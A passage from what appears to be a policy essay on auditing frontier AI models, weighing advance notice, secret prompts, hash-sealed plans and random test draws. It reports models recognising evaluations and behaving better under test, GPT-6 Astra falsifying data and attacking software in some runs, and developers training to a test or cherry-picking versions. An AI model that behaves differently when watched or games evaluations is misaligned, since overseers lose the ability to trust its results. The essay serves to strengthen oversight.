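Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share information that company policy forbids them to share, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the policy and the messages. Either way, colleagues who hear only that the engineer talked to an auditor and then lost the job have good reason to say less to the next auditor.

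The protocol on employee discussions that OpenAI adopted for its pilot in November could make things clearer, since staff on the approved list know they may talk. But an employee who isn't on the list and has bad news to share is worse off, because OpenAI will hear about the conversation first. Publishing a short rule on what any employee may tell an assessor, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would help. The rule would also protect the company, which could show exactly which part of it an employee had broken.

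### A complaint that developers have not needed to make

No developer seems to have publicly rejected an audit of a frontier model as selective, the way Amazon dismissed the test of its facial analysis software in 2019. The nearest case is Chen's reply to Apollo, which was about access because Apollo had no findings yet.

The auditors may have been fair. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in May even though it thought the evidence was poor, and Anthropic wrote in December that it broadly agreed with METR's November report. But developers also have less to complain about when they choose the subject, read the draft and can remove evidence from it. Raji and Buolamwini had no contract with Amazon, so the company could respond to their results only after publication. If an auditor drops an unflattering claim to preserve its relationship with a developer, the developer also has no reason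 to object publicly.

Contracted audits of frontier models give more grounds for the public's complaint that developers steer audits than for the developers' complaint that auditors cherry-pick findings, which is mostly hypothetical. A registry of these audits would at first be more useful for recording what developers refuse and redact than for restraining auditors. The table compares the main engagements on those points.

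| Engagement | Who set the scope | Public before work began? | Main exclusions | Control over publication | Could the auditor report the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI, through guidelines | Apparently not | Whether to release the model; anything that would take over 14 working days | OpenAI had to approve the text | Yes, but only in text that OpenAI approved |
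| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, after discussions with the companies | Apparently not | Non-public facts that companies withheld; any company that left | METR; each company approved the use of its own non-public facts | Partly: important redactions, but not silent exits |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's own Risk Report defined the subject | Apparently not | Anything outside that report | Anthropic could veto or redact | Yes, unless Anthropic had used its veto |
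| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | METR, within the access Anthropic gave | Apparently not; Anthropic announced the access nine weeks in | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Yes, including whether redactions mattered |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce and OpenAI | Yes, but without a list of tests | Published results on internal-only models | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, with a public access log |
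| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Apollo and OpenAI, who now disagree about it | In outline | Employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | Apollo; OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, and it has already complained |

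## Whether advance notice lets developers prepare for the test

A developer that commissions an audit usually knows the scope already, so publishing it mainly informs everyone else. But fixing the scope early also gives the developer several weeks to prepare for what will be tested. It could use that time to repair the weaknesses the tests are designed to find, which everyone should want. It could also train the model to pass those tests and little else, or hold back the version most likely to fail. Telling the developer the subject of a test seems fairly harmless, but revealing the exact questions is much riskier, at least when a lot depends on the result.

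### Improving the model or only its score

Suppose an auditor announces a test of whether a chatbot lies about its own actions, and publishes the 200 prompts it will use. After a month of training, the chatbot lies on 1% of those prompts instead of 8%. The published score alone doesn't show whether the chatbot has become more honest in general, but testing it on 200 new prompts would. If it lies on about 1% of those too, the training has made it more honest and the advance notice did some good. If it still lies on 8%, it has learned only to answer the published prompts honestly.

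Amazon's Rekognition was somewhere in between, since its more even gender results carried over to new photographs but not to its age estimates.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model gains from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena, and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. The copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the score fell from 66.5% for the first copy to 65.9% for the second.

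Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test. That may be a little harsh, because real people write the Arena's prompts, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the model got better at answering them. But the doubled win rate was not a sign of greater general ability.

### Choosing which version to submit

A developer that can rehearse a test can also choose which of its models to submit. Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased models in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

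A developer that submits several versions of a model and reports only the best score can gain from luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

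Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had complained that its models appeared too rarely, so they aren't neutral. Their main proposal is still sensible. They want the site to publish every score, with no retractions, and to limit each company to a few private variants at a time.

An audit registration that names the exact model version stops the developer from switching to another after seeing the auditor's results. The developer could still run the published tests internally on ten candidates before registering, then name the one that scores best. The registration should therefore state how many versions the developer tried, although the auditor would have to trust that number unless it could see the developer's logs.

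### Volkswagen's cars and Denmark's hospitals

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

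Volkswagen needed to know how regulators ran their emissions test in order to cheat on it. Knowing that they would measure nitrogen oxides told the company only what a clean car had to achieve. A secret procedure would have made cheating harder but perhaps not impossible, because a car on laboratory rollers doesn't steer, and software could use that to detect a test whatever speeds the testers chose. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the company's cheating software after independent researchers raised questions in 2014 about emissions in actual use. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its checks.

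Volkswagen is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it can't show how much difference notice usually makes. A randomised trial in Denmark gives a better idea. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, gave 23 public hospitals a date for a meeting with inspectors and led them all to expect an inspection just before it. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

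The inspectors made 16,202 ratings on 113 indicators of quality and safety. The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of ratings with notice and 96.0% without it. After adjustment for the indicator being rated, the pass rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in surprise inspections, a gap that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Ehlers and colleagues had expected a gap of about five points, which this result makes unlikely. But a gap of 2.5 points would still matter, because only 3.5% of ratings fell short with notice.

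The hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, and many Danish doctors already resented the time inspections took. The hospitals inspected without notice also worked to the same national standards as the others, so only the date was secret. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice.

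A frontier developer about to launch a product has incentives more like Volkswagen's than like those of a Danish hospital whose results nobody will publish. There is no evidence that any AI developer has written software to cheat an auditor, but an audit scheme shouldn't depend on developers never being tempted to do so.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt accordingly. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to models' inner workings because this problem increasingly weakens tests of outward behaviour.

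In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models. But Argon's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, also contained significantly more references to being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the good result. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*.

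The same doubt applies to Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But references to being tested appeared in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo thought the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

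There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test, and the model then acted covertly more often. Apollo's head described the experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research group FAR.AI.

Preparation for the test probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and found 53% fewer serious problems with Astra than with Sol. When it excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was still about 57%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a model may notice a test without writing that down.

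A model may detect that it is being tested from clues in the test itself, such as a conveniently placed password or a task that nobody would set at work. Keeping the scope secret from the company wouldn't remove those clues. Apollo's head traced the awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to alignment training, and in an earlier model to training for capability. A language model can therefore learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their detector. Even an honest company that had never heard of the audit could produce a model that behaves better under test.

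Training on a test and recognising it are problems that can still make each other worse. If a developer trains a model on a published test, the model may learn to recognise that test. OpenAI built some of Astra's tests only after training had ended, so the model could not practise on them, but it might still recognise them as tests.

An auditor can reduce the problem by building tests from real work, and should publish how often the model mentioned a test. It could also register a rule in advance, for example that it won't count good behaviour as a pass if the model mentions a test in more than 10% of runs. Bad behaviour would still count, but less than usual, because thinking that nothing is real may make a model careless. AISI faced this difficulty when Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and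 AISI couldn't yet say how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

### Secret questions and sealed plans

The simplest protection against a developer preparing for the test is to publish the domains and behaviours but keep the prompts secret, as in the hypothetical 60-cell audit. A developer that knows the auditor will test for lying in fraud tasks, but does not have the prompts, has to make the model more honest in such tasks generally.

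The auditor can check whether the developer prepared for the test. It could write 200 prompts for each cell, publish a random half before the audit and keep the rest secret. If, across the whole audit, the model misbehaves on 1% of the published prompts and 6% of the secret ones, most of its apparent safety on the published prompts comes from preparation. OpenAI runs a similar check on its own models. Half the prompts in its standard test of attacks on safeguards come from an attacking program that it didn't use to produce training data.

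Secret prompts are usually good for only one audit, because an auditor who tests a model through the developer's servers sends the developer every prompt. On Chatbot Arena, companies that hosted their own models could collect all the prompts those models received, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Secrecy also keeps the developer from pointing out a badly written prompt until the prompt has already produced a result.

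Readers will want to know that the auditor didn't rewrite the secret part after seeing the results. A sealed plan can show this with a hash, the code that reveals any change to a file:

1. The auditor writes the full plan, including the prompts, and adds a long random number to the file.
2. The auditor computes the file's hash and publishes it in a dated public register.
3. The auditor runs the tests.
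4. The auditor publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the register.

The random number stops the developer from guessing the plan. If the file listed only which 10 of the 60 cells the auditor will test, in a standard form, there would be about 75 billion possible lists. A computer that checked ten billion hashes a second could try them all in under eight seconds and find the match. With a random number of 256 bits (about 77 digits) in the file, no computer could try every possibility.

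If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, the auditor can put them in a second file with its own hash and have a third party open it.

A matching hash proves that the plan hasn't changed, but an auditor could seal five different plans and open only the one that suits the results. The register should therefore accept only one plan per audit, or require the auditor to open every plan they sealed. No one can tell from a hash whether an auditor privately showed the plan to a friendly developer, or whether the tests were poor.

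### Drawing tests at random

When there isn't time to test everything, the auditor and the developer can agree on a long list of cells and choose some at random to test. They first publish all 60 cells. The developer then freezes the model by committing to one version and depositing a hash of its files. Somebody draws the cells only after that, using a source of randomness that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery on a date named in advance. If the draw came before the freeze, the developer could spend the time in between preparing the model for the chosen cells.

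Suppose six of the 60 cells are weak and the auditor draws 20. The draw leaves 40 cells untested, so the chance that all six weak ones are among them is

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 × 35/55 ≈ 7.7%.

With a draw of only 10 cells, the chance of missing all six rises to about 32%.

Even when a weak cell is drawn, 200 runs detect a 5% rate of misbehaviour only about 79% of the time. The chance that no weak cell sets off an alarm is therefore about 15% with a draw of 20 cells and 42% with a draw of 10. An auditor who can test all 60 cells should do so.

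The draw may also leave out the cells that matter most. A draw of 20 has about a 12% chance of leaving out all five of the primary cyberattack cells. It would be better to always test those five and draw the other 15 from the remaining 55.

Random selection helps with both complaints about selectivity because neither side picks the cells, but it works only if the developer can't edit the list. If a developer knows its six weak cells and can strike them all, the auditor will miss them however many of the remaining 54 it tests. Striking just three would raise the chance that a draw of 20 misses every weak cell from 7.7% to about 27%. If refused cells stay on the list, the draw will include at least one of the six about 92% of the time, and the report will have to record the refusal.

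A draw also can't stop a developer from preparing for its own weak spots. If the developer knows which six cells are weak, it can train on those six before the freeze, no matter which 20 are drawn. That is welcome if the improvement is real, but the auditor still needs secret prompts to check.

The freeze also has a limit, because customers may later get a different version from the one the auditor tested. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cars because they captured ordinary driving. An auditor can similarly open ordinary customer accounts a few months after the audit and repeat some of the tests with new prompts and no notice. This doesn't work for a model the developer uses only internally, so the auditor couldn't run a surprise test on the unreleased model in the invented audit until it went on sale.
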